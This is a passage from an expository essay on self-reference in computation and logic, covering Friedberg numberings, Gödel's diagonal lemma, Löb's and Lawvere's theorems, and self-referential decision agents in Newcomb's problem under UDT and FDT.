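The theorems can also fail for the opposite reason, when a system has an interpreter but no computable substitution. A *numbering* of the partial computable functions assigns each of them at least one code. According to Kavvos, a numbering is *acceptable* if it covers every partial computable function and has both an interpreter and a computable operation S. All ordinary programming languages meet these conditions.

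In 1958 Richard Friedberg constructed a numbering in which every partial computable function has exactly one code. *Characteristics of Minimal Effective Programming Systems* (Moelius, 2012) discusses such numberings. They have an interpreter, a single program that can compute the result of running any code on any input. But no two codes compute the same function, so T(n) = n + 1 has no fixed point and Rogers' theorem fails. Kleene's theorem also fails, because if f(x,y) is the result of running program x + 1 on y, a solution e would have to compute the same function as e + 1. Since Kleene's proof works wherever S is computable, a Friedberg numbering cannot have a computable S. Liu's *An Enumeration of the Primitive Recursive Functions Without Repetition* constructs a similar list for primitive recursive functions, where T(n) = n + 1 again has no fixed point.

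A Friedberg numbering can't serve as an ordinary programming language, because no compiler could translate Python into it. Such a compiler would give two Python programs the same code exactly when they compute the same function. We could then decide whether any two Python programs are equivalent by compiling both and comparing the results, which would solve the halting problem.

Kavvos also reports a 1980 result by Riccardi, a student of the computer scientist John Case, who found numberings in which Rogers' theorem holds and Kleene's does not. The possibilities are then as follows:

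| System | Computable S | Interpreter | Kleene's theorem | Rogers' theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary programming language | yes | yes | holds | holds |
| primitive recursive programs, TINY | yes | no | holds | fails |
| Friedberg numbering | no | yes | fails | fails |
| Riccardi's numberings | no | yes | fails | holds |

Kavvos calls numberings that are not acceptable "pathological" and sets them aside. This seems reasonable for agents written in real programming languages, but not for languages in which every program halts, because people use those when they need a guarantee that a program will finish.

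Case's group studied the unusual numberings to find out which programming techniques depend on which others. Case's web page *Machine Self-Reference* describes a theorem of another student, James Royer. By this theorem, neither self-reference nor if-then-else is enough to build the other, but the two together are enough to build every other control structure.

Yury Ershov generalized Rogers' theorem by proving that every *precomplete* numbering has fixed points, even if it numbers objects other than functions. Terwijn describes precompleteness in terms of computations that are supposed to return a code but may run forever. In a precomplete numbering, we can replace any such computation with one that always returns a code, and this code is equivalent to the original's whenever the original returns one. In an ordinary programming language, the replacement immediately returns a program that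 will carry out the original computation later and then run the result. The function g in the direct proof of Rogers' theorem works this way. *Fixed point theorems for precomplete numberings* (2018) shows that one strong form of the theorem holds only in precomplete numberings.

### How fast the programs run

Jones measured the overhead of self-reference in 1#, a small language by the mathematician Lawrence Moss in which programs and data are strings of the symbols `1` and `#`. Moss had proved Kleene's theorem for 1# by a slightly different method, without S. In that proof, a program q turns any program r into a new program that runs r on r's own text, then applies f to the result and y. Running q on its own text gives the self-referential program e.

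For a simple task f, the program that Moss's method produced took between 20,000 and 40,000 steps, depending on the implementation, to compute its own source before it used its input. Kleene's construction, which Jones implemented in the same language, ran about twice as slowly. Much of the time went into reading and copying strings one symbol at a time. In a variant of 1# where an assignment takes a single step however long the string, Moss's construction ran roughly twice as fast. In TINY the copying takes a constant number of steps, because the program handles references to stored text rather than the text itself.

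The set-up takes the same time for every input, so it matters little when an agent has a long calculation to do, but it can take up most of the running time of a short one. For example, if f(x,y) = y, the constructed program computes its whole source, ignores it and returns its input. Guillaume Bonfante removed this waste by adding a step to S that deletes instructions whose results the program never uses.

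Running the source code can take far longer than computing it, as with the factorial program in the previous section, which takes exponential time. Jones expects Moss's construction to have the same problem, and leaves open whether one can avoid it without slowing down every other program.

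## Gödel's diagonal lemma and the argument common to all these results

Sentences of arithmetic can refer to themselves in much the same way as programs. A formula is a finite string of symbols, so it can be coded as a number, and another formula can contain that number. The diagonal lemma guarantees that, for every property that arithmetic can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. Gödel used one case of the lemma in 1931, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap published a general version in 1934.

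### Formulas about formulas and programs

The language of arithmetic has symbols for 0, 1, addition, multiplication and equality, and logical expressions such as "not", "if … then", "for every number" and "there is a number". It has no symbols for texts or programs. O'Connor (2019), in *How can basic arithmetic make a self-referential sentence?*, builds them from pairs of numbers. The pair (x,y) has the code

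(x + y + 1)(x + y)/2 + y,

so the code of (2,3) is 18, and no other pair has that code. Formulas then become pairs of pairs. O'Connor represents 0 by the pair (0,0), 1 by (1,0), and an equation X = Y by (4,(X,Y)), with the codes of the two sides in place of X and Y. In this scheme the equation 0 = 0 has the code 10, and the false equation 0 = 1 has the code 23.

To describe the run of a program, we also need lists of any length, because a run can have any number of steps while a formula has a fixed number of variables. Gödel found a way to pack a list into two numbers, a and b. Counting from 0, item i of the list is the remainder when we divide a by 1 + (i + 1)b. For example, a = 52 and b = 2 encode the list 1, 2, 3, because 52 leaves remainders 1, 2 and 3 when divided by 3, 5 and 7. The claim "program e returns z on input x" then becomes "there is a number that encodes a complete run of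 program e on x, ending with the output z". Kleene's interpreter U searches for such a number, while the formula is true exactly when one exists.

*Peano arithmetic*, or PA, is the standard system of axioms for the natural numbers, with rules for addition and multiplication and the principle of induction. If f is a total computable function and f(n) = m, then PA proves that m is the only number that satisfies the formula for f with input n. This holds even in Robinson arithmetic, which is too weak to prove x + y = y + x. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (Oberhoff, 2024) compares the formula for f to source code. To run it on an input, we search through all proofs until we find one that gives the output.

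### The lemma and its proof

Let sub(n,m) be the code of the formula we get by replacing the variable x in formula number n with the number m. Like Kleene's S, sub only edits text, so it is total and computable, and PA proves the value of sub(n,m) for each n and m. We write ⌜ψ⌝ for the code of ψ, PA ⊢ ψ for "PA proves ψ", and ↔ for "if and only if".

The diagonal lemma concerns any formula F(y) that makes a claim about a single number y, such as "y is even". For every such formula there is a sentence ψ with

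PA ⊢ ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝).

To prove this, let θ(x) be the formula "sub(x,x) has property F", or in full, "there is a y such that y = sub(x,x) and F(y)". Let k be the code of θ(x), and let ψ be θ(k). Then ψ means that sub(k,k) has property F. By definition, sub(k,k) is the code of the sentence we get by replacing x with k in the formula whose code is k. That sentence is θ(k), which is ψ, so sub(k,k) = ⌜ψ⌝. PA proves this equation, so it proves that ψ holds if and only if ⌜ψ⌝ has property F.

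The proof follows Kleene's step by step:

| Kleene's recursion theorem | Diagonal lemma |
|---|---|
| S(p,x) writes x into program p | sub(n,m) writes m into formula n |
| a task f(x,y) for a program with code x | a property F(y) of a formula with code y |
| φ_d(x,y) ≃ f(S(x,x),y) | θ(x) ↔ F(sub(x,x)) |
| e = S(d,d) | ⌜ψ⌝ = sub(k,k), where k = ⌜θ(x)⌝ |
| φ_e(y) ≃ φ_d(d,y) ≃ f(S(d,d),y) ≃ f(e,y) | ψ ↔ θ(k) ↔ F(sub(k,k)) ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝) |

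The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* notes that in the usual coding schemes, the number k cannot be the code of θ(k) itself. Programs cannot quote their whole text for the same reason. The sentence ψ contains only the code of the shorter formula θ(x) and instructions for computing ψ's code from that code. The lemma also has a version for two sentences, each equivalent to a claim about the codes of both, which corresponds to Smullyan's theorem about two programs.

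Philosophers disagree about whether ψ really refers to itself. Buldt (2016), in *On fixed points, diagonalization, and self-reference*, argues that the lemma yields only an equivalence, and that we add the self-reference when we interpret it. Others think it is enough that ψ contains an expression whose value is ψ's own code. Buldt seems right that the equivalence alone does not make a sentence refer to itself. For example, if F(y) is the formula y = y, PA proves both 0 = 0 and the claim that the code of 0 = 0 has property F. The two are therefore equivalent in PA, but 0 = 0 is not about itself. The ψ constructed in the proof, however, does compute its own code, as does the program from Kleene's proof. The results below need only the equivalence, so they hold on either view.

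### "I am not provable" and "I am not true"

A program can satisfy a contradictory equation by never halting, as the fixed points of the transformation R do. But every sentence of arithmetic is either true or false, so none can be true exactly when it is false. The diagonal lemma does not produce such a sentence because it applies only to properties that a formula can express, which include provability but not truth.

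A program can check a proof line by line, making sure that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. There is therefore a formula for "p encodes a proof of sentence y", and if we put "there is a p such that" in front of it, we get a formula for "y is provable". From now on, □A stands for the sentence "A is provable in PA". Applying the lemma to "y is not provable" gives Gödel's sentence G, with

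PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G.

Suppose PA proved G. The proof could be checked step by step within PA, so PA would also prove □G. But from G, PA would prove ¬□G, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. In that case G is true, because G states that PA does not prove it.

PA does not prove ¬G either, but showing this requires a stronger assumption than consistency. If PA proved ¬G, it would prove that G has a proof, although G has none. A consistent theory can prove false claims of this kind, so we have to assume that whenever PA proves that a search will succeed, the search does succeed.

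In 1936 the logician John Rosser removed this assumption by using a different sentence. Oberhoff derives a sentence of this kind from a program that looks for proofs about itself and then does the opposite:

```
X(f):  for p = 0, 1, 2, ...
           if p is a proof that f(f) does not return 1:  return 1
           if p is a proof that f(f) returns 1:          return 0
```

Here f is the text of a program and f(f) is that program's output on its own text. If PA proved either that X(X) returns 1 or that it does not, X would find the earliest such proof when run on its own text and return a result that contradicts it. Because that run would be finite, PA would also prove what X returned, so PA would be inconsistent. If PA is consistent, it therefore proves neither claim, and X(X) runs forever. The sentence "X(X) does not return 1" is then true, but PA does not prove it. The same construction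 gives both a program that never halts and a sentence that PA cannot decide.

The lemma also applies to proofs of limited length. Yanofsky describes sentences due to the logician Rohit Parikh, each equivalent to "this sentence has no proof shorter than n symbols". If PA is consistent, the sentence is true, and PA can prove it by checking that no text shorter than n symbols is a proof of it. For a large n, such a proof is extremely long. However, PA has a short proof that the sentence is provable. If the sentence had no proof at all, it would have none shorter than n symbols, so the check would succeed and would itself be a proof. The length limit has a similar effect to the 1,000-step limit in the transformation R′, which turned a program that never halted into one that returns 0.

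For truth, the result is different. Suppose there were a formula Tr(y) such that PA proves Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. Applying the lemma to "not Tr(y)" gives a sentence L with

PA ⊢ L ↔ ¬Tr(⌜L⌝).

But PA would also prove Tr(⌜L⌝) ↔ L, so it would prove L ↔ ¬L and be inconsistent. Alfred Tarski concluded that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. No such formula Tr exists, so the language has no sentence "I am not true". *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* stresses that this does not rule out a formula that defines truth for some restricted class of sentences, or a definition of arithmetical truth in a stronger language.

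Tarski's theorem gives another way to see that PA is incomplete. A formula can express provability but not truth, so the provable sentences cannot be exactly the true ones. If everything PA proves is true, some true sentence is unprovable.

*Löb's Theorem*, a 2016 paper on formal proofs as programs, explains the difference between truth and provability by comparing truth to an evaluator, a program that takes the text of a sentence and computes its value. To evaluate a sentence about its own truth, the evaluator must first evaluate that same sentence, so it never finishes. A claim that a sentence is provable only mentions the sentence's text, so we can state it without evaluating anything.

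### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite of Gödel's sentence, a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability:

PA ⊢ H ↔ □H.

H could be provable and true, or unprovable and false, and neither possibility contradicts the equivalence. The corresponding program runs its own code and returns whatever it gets, and it never halts. One might therefore expect H to be unprovable. Löb, in *Solution of a problem of Leon Henkin*, settled the question in 1955, and the answer is that PA proves H. This follows from a more general theorem:

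If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

The proof uses the diagonal lemma and three conditions on provability, which hold for all sentences A and B:

- **D1:** If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A.
- **D2:** PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **D3:** PA ⊢ □A → □□A.

D1 holds because a proof is finite, so PA can verify it. D2 holds because we can write a proof of A → B, then a proof of A, and add B as the last line to get a proof of B. D3 is D1 carried out inside PA, and it is by far the hardest of the three to prove. Gödel only sketched the argument that needs D3, and the sequel he announced never appeared. According to Oberhoff, David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave the first rigorous treatment in 1939. Löb later simplified their conditions.

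Now assume that PA ⊢ □P → P. The proof of P takes ten steps:

| Step | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → P) | diagonal lemma for "if y is provable, then P" |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → P)) | step 1 and D1 |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → P) | step 2 and D2 |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □P) | step 3 and D2 |
| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | D3 |
| 6 | □ψ → □P | steps 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ → P | step 6 and the assumption |
| 8 | ψ | steps 1 and 7 |
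| 9 | □ψ | step 8 and D1 |
| 10 | P | steps 7 and 9 |

The 2016 paper illustrates ψ with the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose that this sentence has a proof. Then there is also a proof that it is provable, and combining the two gives a proof that Santa Claus exists. The argument so far (steps 1 to 6) does not use the assumption that a proof of Santa Claus's existence would guarantee that he exists. With that assumption, we can conclude that if the sentence is provable, Santa Claus exists. This is the sentence itself, so we have proved it. It is therefore provable, and Santa Claus exists.

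PA does not prove the assumption in this case, but it does when P is self-fulfilling, meaning that a proof of P would make P true. For example, let e be a program that computes its own code, searches through all proofs in PA, and returns 1 if it finds a proof that e returns 1. Let P be "e returns 1". PA proves □P → P, because if there is a proof of P, the search will reach it and e will return 1. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. So a proof exists, and e finds it and returns 1. Unlike the program that runs its own code, e does not need its own result before it can finish, because the proof is a finite text that does not repeat the search. Later sections use this reasoning to make two programs cooperate, and to explain the misleading "spurious proofs" that some agents find about their own actions.

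For other claims, Löb's theorem limits what PA can prove. Everything PA proves about the natural numbers is true, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, PA proves "if P is provable, then P" only when it proves P. Let P be 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

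These results depend on which formula expresses provability, as well as on which sentences are provable. Under Rosser's definition, a sentence is provable if it has a proof and no disproof with an equal or smaller code. If PA is consistent, the same sentences are provable in this sense as in the usual one. But PA proves that no sentence and its negation are both provable in Rosser's sense, so Rosser's formula cannot satisfy all three conditions. Two formulas can therefore be true of the same numbers and still differ in what PA proves about them, just as two programs with different texts can behave alike.

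If we replace "provable" with "true" in the Santa Claus sentence, we get Curry's paradox, which would prove anything without assumptions. Yanofsky derives a version of it by applying the diagonal lemma to "if the sentence with code x holds, then A", and leaves it as an apparently real paradox that might require restricting the lemma. Tarski's theorem already provides a restriction, because it shows that no formula can define truth. If A is false, the quoted phrase means that the sentence with code x is false, so a formula for it would define truth. No such formula exists, so the lemma does not apply.

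### Lawvere's theorem

All the proofs so far apply something to a description of itself. *Naming and diagonalization, from Cantor to Gödel to Kleene* traces this to functions whose names are among their own possible inputs. *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (Lawvere, 2006; first published in 1969) proves a single theorem that underlies the arguments of Cantor, Gödel and Tarski. Lawvere states it in category theory, a general theory of mathematical structures, but the version for sets needs only a table.

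Let the table have one row and one column for each member of a set A, and let each cell contain a member of a set B. We write E(a,x) for the cell in row a and column x. Lawvere's theorem is that if every function from A to B appears as a row, then every function g from B to B has a fixed point. The proof has four lines:

1. Let h(x) = g(E(x,x)), which is the diagonal after we apply g to each cell.
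2. Since h is a function from A to B, it is some row a, so E(a,x) = h(x) for every x.
3. In column a, this gives E(a,a) = h(a) = g(E(a,a)).
4. So g leaves E(a,a) unchanged.

Roberts (2021), in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument*, examines how little this proof requires. The proof must use x twice, as both row and column, but it never has to discard anything.

If some function g from B to B has no fixed point, then no table with cells from B contains every function from A to B as a row. This is the diagonal argument, which Lawvere calls "just the contrapositive of our theorem". For Cantor's table, g swaps 0 and 1. Roberts mentions that Cantor's original proof used the letters m and w instead.

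The argument does not need the diagonal. Yanofsky shows that in each column we may choose which row to differ from, as long as we choose every row at least once. Yanofsky asks whether self-reference has any real role in these impossibility results, and in Cantor's theorem it seems not to.

For ordinary sets, the theorem never gives an interesting fixed point. If B has two different members b and c, let g send b to c and everything else to b. This g has no fixed point, so a complete table exists only when B has a single member. But the proof needs only the row h, so we can allow a smaller collection of functions, such as the computable ones, and check whether h is still among them. Buldt describes the two possible outcomes. If the transformed diagonal is a row, there is a fixed point where that row crosses the diagonal. Otherwise, we have found a function that the table leaves out.

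For the diagonal lemma, the rows are the formulas with one free variable and the columns are the numbers. The cell in row n and column m contains the sentence we get by substituting m for the variable in formula n. The diagonal sentence in column m has the code sub(m,m). If we replace each sentence A on the diagonal with F(⌜A⌝), the sentence in column m becomes F(sub(m,m)), which is equivalent to θ(m). The transformed diagonal is therefore equivalent, entry by entry, to the row of θ, and that row crosses the original diagonal at ψ.

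The earlier results can be sorted in the same way:

| Result | Contents of a cell | Transformation | Is the transformed diagonal a row? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor's theorem | 0 or 1 | swap 0 and 1 | no | no list contains every sequence |
| Halting problem | an output or a blank | flip outputs, fill blanks with 1 | no | no program can detect every blank |
| Tarski's theorem | true or false | swap true and false | no | no formula defines truth |
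| d(x) ≃ U(x,x) + 1 | an output or a blank | add 1 to outputs, leave blanks | yes | d never halts on its own code |
| Rogers' theorem | a program | T | yes, in behavior | some e behaves like T(e) |
| Diagonal lemma | a sentence | A becomes F(⌜A⌝) | yes, up to provable equivalence | PA ⊢ ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝) |

Kleene's theorem and quines belong with Rogers' theorem, since we can derive them from it. Gödel's sentence is the case of the diagonal lemma where F is "not provable". Löb's theorem does not fit in the table, because it also requires the three conditions on provability.

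Yanofsky's derivation of the diagonal lemma treats provably equivalent formulas as a single object, and *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* points out that this can fail. In O'Connor's scheme, for example, 0 = 0 has the code 10 and 1 = 1 has the code 40. PA proves both sentences, so they are equivalent, but the property "y = 10" holds only for the first code. Replacing A with F(⌜A⌝) can therefore turn equivalent sentences into inequivalent ones. The same problem arises in Rogers' theorem when T treats two programs with the same behavior differently. For these two results, we have to repeat Lawvere's proof with the codes themselves, as the direct proofs do. Tarski's theorem does not have this problem, since equivalent sentences have equivalent negations, and Lawvere derives it directly.

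The survey also describes a complete table whose cells can have many different values. Its rows, columns and cells are all sets of natural numbers. For every function in the table, each number in the output must depend on only finitely many numbers in the input, and adding numbers to the input must never remove any from the output. We can write any such function as a set of instructions, each with a code. For example, 14 means "always output 4", and 98 means "output 7 if the input contains 1 and 2". The row {14, 98} therefore turns {1} into {4}, and {1, 2} into {4, 7}.

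Every function that satisfies the two conditions is a row of this table and therefore has a fixed point. The function that outputs exactly the numbers missing from its input has no fixed point, but it breaks the second condition, because adding a number to the input removes it from the output. Programs that call other programs are similarly restricted, since they cannot in general detect that a program they call will never answer.

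Negation can also have a fixed point if the cells contain probabilities. The function that turns a probability p into 1 − p leaves 1/2 unchanged, and every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. *Fixed Point Discussion*, an online essay from 2018, classes this as a topological fixed point and contrasts it with diagonal ones. A diagonal argument constructs its fixed point by giving a function its own code, while a topological argument generally proves only that one exists.

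## A decision procedure that refers to itself

We can use Kleene's recursion theorem to turn a decision rule into a program that applies the rule to itself. We first write the rule so that it takes any program x and searches for the consequences of each action x might take. The theorem then gives us a program that runs this search on its own code.

### From a template to an agent

The template f takes two texts: the code x of an agent program and the code w of a world program. A program can check proofs in PA, so f can go through every text up to some fixed length N and pick out the proofs it needs:

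```
f(x, w):  best := none;  choice := 1
          for each text p of at most N characters:
              if p proves "if program x returns a on input w, then program w returns u"
              for some action a and number u, and u is higher than best:
                  best := u;  choice := a
          return choice
```

There are only finitely many texts of at most N characters, so f always returns an action. By Kleene's theorem, some program e satisfies

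φ_e(w) = f(e,w) for every w.

Given a world program w, e computes its own code and looks for proofs of statements of the form "if program e returns a on input w, then program w returns u". It then returns the action with the highest u. e needs its own text to write these statements, but it never runs that text, so it avoids the endless loop of the program that runs its own code.

This is the decision rule from *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. Slepnev says that anyone could implement it in an ordinary programming language, but that it is completely impractical. With an alphabet of 100 symbols and a limit of only 50 characters, the search would cover more than 10^100 texts.

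### The agent in Newcomb's problem

The world program in the first section called an agent without inputs. Since e takes the text of the world as its input, the world program now has to compute its own text too:

```
w:  me := the text of w, computed by quining
    box2 := 0 if U(e, me) = 2, otherwise 1000000
    return box2 + (1000 if U(e, me) = 2, otherwise 0)
```

As before, the first call to the agent is the prediction and the second is the act. Action 2 means taking both boxes. We construct e first and then use it to write w. In Slepnev's original version, neither program takes an input, and the agent has both source codes from the start. Smullyan's theorem about two programs covers that case.

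PA has easy proofs of two implications:

- If e returns 1 on input w, then w returns 1,000,000.
- If e returns 2 on input w, then w returns 1,000.

To prove the first, suppose e returns 1. Then both tests in w fail, so `box2` holds 1,000,000 and w adds nothing to it. To prove the second, suppose e returns 2. Then `box2` holds 0 and w adds 1,000. The number N is part of the text of e, so it also appears in these proofs, but it has only about log N digits. If N is large enough, both proofs fit within the limit and e finds them.

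It remains to show that no other implication e finds makes it return anything but 1. Let a be the action that e returns and u the payoff in the implication that made it choose a. PA proves "if e returns a, then w returns u". The runs of e and w are finite, so PA also proves what each of them returns. If w returned anything other than u, PA would prove that w returns two different numbers, and would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, w returns u. Since e found the first implication, u is at least 1,000,000, and w returns that much only if e returns 1. Therefore e takes only the second box and gets the million.

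The first part of this argument works for every world program that halts. Whenever e proves an implication for at least one action, it receives the payoff in the best implication, because taking that action makes the "if" part true.

### Reasoning from an action that the agent does not take

In Newcomb's problem, e does not return 2, so the "if" part of the second implication is false. In ordinary logic, an if-then statement with a false "if" part is true whether or not the "then" part is true. "If e returns 2, then w returns 1,000" is therefore true, but so is "if e returns 2, then w returns 5,000,000". If e found a proof of the latter, it would take both boxes.

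Such a proof exists, because PA can follow the whole run of e, prove that e returns 1 and conclude that e does not return 2. This implies "if e returns 2, then w returns 5,000,000". But no such proof is short. Suppose PA had a proof that e does not return 2, short enough that a few more lines would still fit within N characters. Adding those lines would give a proof of "if e returns 2, then w returns 5,000,000". Then e would find it, and by the previous argument w would have to return at least 5,000,000, which it never does. So every proof that rules out action 2 is at least about N characters long. The same holds for proofs that rule out action 1, and for proofs that e *does* return 1, since those rule out action 2. Within the limit, e finds one payoff for each action and no contradiction.

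After finding the two easy proofs, e cannot rule out 2 by repeating our argument that it will return 1. As readers commenting on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* pointed out, our argument assumed that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem PA cannot prove this if it is true. PA can prove the weaker claim that no contradiction has a proof below a given length. But if a short proof of that claim were enough to complete the argument, e would have a short proof that it does not return 2, which we have just excluded.

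Another reader proposed adding the agent's rule of choice as an axiom: if one action implies a higher payoff than another, the agent does not take the second. This makes the theory inconsistent. From the two easy implications, the new axiom gives "the agent does not return 2", so "if the agent returns 2, the payoff is 10,000,000" is true. Applying the axiom to this implication and the one for action 1 gives "the agent does not return 1". So the agent returns neither action, although it must return one of them. PA can already prove what e's rule of choice is from the text of e, but that rule refers to implications with *short proofs*, while the new axiom refers to implications that are *true*.

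A second example from the same discussion shows that an agent can choose badly even when the statements it relies on are true. Suppose that action 1 has a payoff of 1,000 and action 2 has a payoff of 5. Instead of looking for proofs, the agent uses a subroutine that assigns probabilities to statements. The subroutine assigns 99 per cent to "if the agent returns 1, the payoff is 1" and 99 per cent to "if the agent returns 2, the payoff is 5". The agent therefore picks action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent did not return 1, so checking them against the facts would not reveal a fault in the subroutine.

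Proofs solve this problem only if the agent finds the right ones. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyses agents that keep the first proof they find for each action. Such agents can settle on "spurious" proofs. A later section explains these proofs and a diagonal step that prevents them. The length limit N is also a problem, because we can't tell from the world program how large it must be. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) removes the limit by giving the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether PA proves a given statement. No program can do this, so the agent is no longer an ordinary program.

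### What the agent needs its own code for

The two easy proofs would hold for any program in place of e, because they use only the places where w calls e. A much simpler agent could run the world with each call replaced by the constant 1, run it again with 2, and choose the number that gives the better result. When a reader asked what the proof search adds, Slepnev answered "Admittedly, not much", except when the world contains a different program that provably returns the same value as the agent.

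One of Nesov's world programs is of this kind. The agent's action is an explicit input, and the predictor agent2 from the first section makes the forecast:

```
world3(action):  box2 := 0 if agent2() = 2, otherwise 1000000
                 return box2 + (1000 if action = 2, otherwise 0)
```

The simple agent tries both values of `action`. Whatever agent2 returns, action 2 pays 1,000 more than action 1, so the agent takes both boxes. If agent2 predicts this correctly, the second box is empty. The proof-searching agent treats world3, with its own action filled in, as a single program without inputs. If it can prove that agent2 returns the same action as e, the two implications from the original problem follow, and it takes only the second box.

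e's knowledge of its own code matters here because a proof in PA that agent2 and e return the same action has to compare their texts. If agent2 is a copy of e with different variable names, the proof can match the two runs step by step. If agent2 computes the same action by an unfamiliar method, the proof may be longer than N characters, or the only proof in PA may be one that traces both programs to the end. e then fails to prove that the actions are the same, even though it has both complete texts.

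Benson-Tilsen points out another way to avoid self-reference when the payoff depends only on the action and not on how the agent computes it. The agent could put other programs in its own place and prove what payoff each would get. This would give correct results, but Benson-Tilsen wants to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by logical deduction, which requires statements about the agent's own program.

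### Agents that are formulas

The diagonal lemma gives a similar agent that is a formula rather than a program. Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, defines agents that choose between cooperating and defecting. In a simplified version, the formula A(u) is true if the agent cooperates in the world with code u, and false if it defects. Let F(y,u) be the formula

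There are numbers a > b such that PA proves that world u yields a if formula y is true of u, and b if it is not.

This corresponds to the template f, with y as the code of an arbitrary agent. The diagonal lemma also works for formulas with an extra variable, so there is a formula A with

PA ⊢ A(u) ↔ F(⌜A⌝,u).

The agent therefore cooperates in world u exactly when PA proves that it gets more utility by cooperating than by defecting. A reader objected that the diagonal lemma applies only to formulas and that "PA proves" is not one. Nisan replied that the phrase stands for the provability formula, written □ in the previous section. The objection would have been right if the agent used truth instead of provability, since no formula defines truth.

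| | Program agent | Formula agent |
|---|---|---|
| rule for an arbitrary agent | f(x,w) | F(y,u) |
| source of self-reference | Kleene's theorem | diagonal lemma |
| proofs that count | at most N characters | any length |
| decision | output of a finite search | truth value of A(u) |

The formula agent needs no limit on proof length, but nobody can run it. Evaluating A(u) requires knowing whether a proof of any length exists, and no program can decide this in general. Nisan's full definition also includes the diagonal step and a second input that specifies which player the agent is. Under a mild consistency assumption, this agent makes a definite choice, but PA does not prove which one.

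Nisan's rule treats the two actions differently, because the agent defects by default and cooperates only if PA proves that cooperating gives a higher payoff. The agent cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against itself, where mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator −1. Nisan also wanted to show that the agent defects when the two labels are swapped, since mutual defection is then the better outcome. It does so only if PA has no proof that cooperating gives a higher payoff. Nisan at first left this as a conjecture, because it was not clear how to rule out such a proof, and later proved it in the comments.

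### Quining in updateless decision theory

Slepnev's agent was an attempt to make *updateless decision theory* (UDT) precise. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) first set out UDT for an agent that has its own source code S and an input X containing all its memories and observations. The agent has to choose an output Y. Dai notes that "run S" doesn't tell the agent how to choose, because the question is what S should be. Instead, the agent considers what would follow if S returned Y on input X.

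Some consequences are easy to trace, because any program that calls S with input X receives Y. Others are less direct, because a program may instead call S′, which has a different text but always returns the same output as S, or call a program that returns only the first bit of that output. Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that estimates how likely each consequence is, but does not explain how the agent should find such connections. Slepnev's proof search replaces this subroutine with a definite method, but ignores everything that the agent cannot prove.

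The agent is called "updateless" because it still counts outcomes that its observations have ruled out. In one of Dai's examples, the agent has $100 and a predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for the $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and discards the other possibility keeps its money, but Dai's agent considers both outcomes. If the prediction is reliable, a program that pays ends up with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while a program that refuses has $100 either way. Dai's agent therefore pays.

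In a later version of the theory, the agent chooses a whole *policy* π, which assigns an output to every possible input. We can write it as

e(x) = π*(x), where π* is the policy π with the highest E(payoff | program e follows π).

Here E(payoff | …) is the expected payoff given the condition after the bar. The program e appears on both sides, and the recursion theorem provides a program that can refer to itself in the condition.

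*Identity and quining in UDT* says that this self-reference serves to identify which parts of the world the agent's decision affects. The agent cannot work out its output before deciding, but if it finds a copy of its program elsewhere, it can conclude that the copy will return the same output on the same input, whatever that output is.

The post also argues that source code is the wrong basis for this. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the predictor always simulates a standard UDT agent, whoever is choosing. A UDT agent finds its own program inside the predictor, takes only the second box and gets $1,000,000. Any other agent can take both boxes and get $1,001,000, since the prediction does not depend on its choice. As a remedy, the post proposes that the agent consider its origin, including who built it and why.

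Commenters objected that one can construct a similar problem to penalize any decision program. The UDT agent is also right about the consequences of its output, because if its program took both boxes, the simulated copy would too, and the agent would get only $1,000. But the example does show that a designer who knew about this predictor would have reason to build an agent with different code.

### The equation of functional decision theory

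*Functional decision theory*, or FDT, is a related theory that uses a diagram of dependencies instead of a search for proofs. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, define it by the following equation, number (4) in their paper:

FDT(P, G, x) := argmax_a E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))

P is a probability distribution representing the agent's beliefs, and G is a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The agent's observations are x, and V is the payoff. The operation do(X = a) sets X to a and recalculates only the variables that depend on X according to the arrows. "argmax_a" gives the action a with the highest expected payoff.

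The underlined letters form part of a name. For example, if x is 3, then Zx̲ is the variable called Z3. So FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) is the name of a variable in the agent's model that represents the output of this same procedure when it runs on P, G and x. The expression on the left, without underlining, is the action that the procedure returns.

In Newcomb's problem, arrows lead from this variable both to the agent's act and to the prediction. Suppose that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. When the procedure sets the variable to "one box", the second box is full with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff is

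0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000.

When it sets the variable to "both boxes", the expected payoff is

0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

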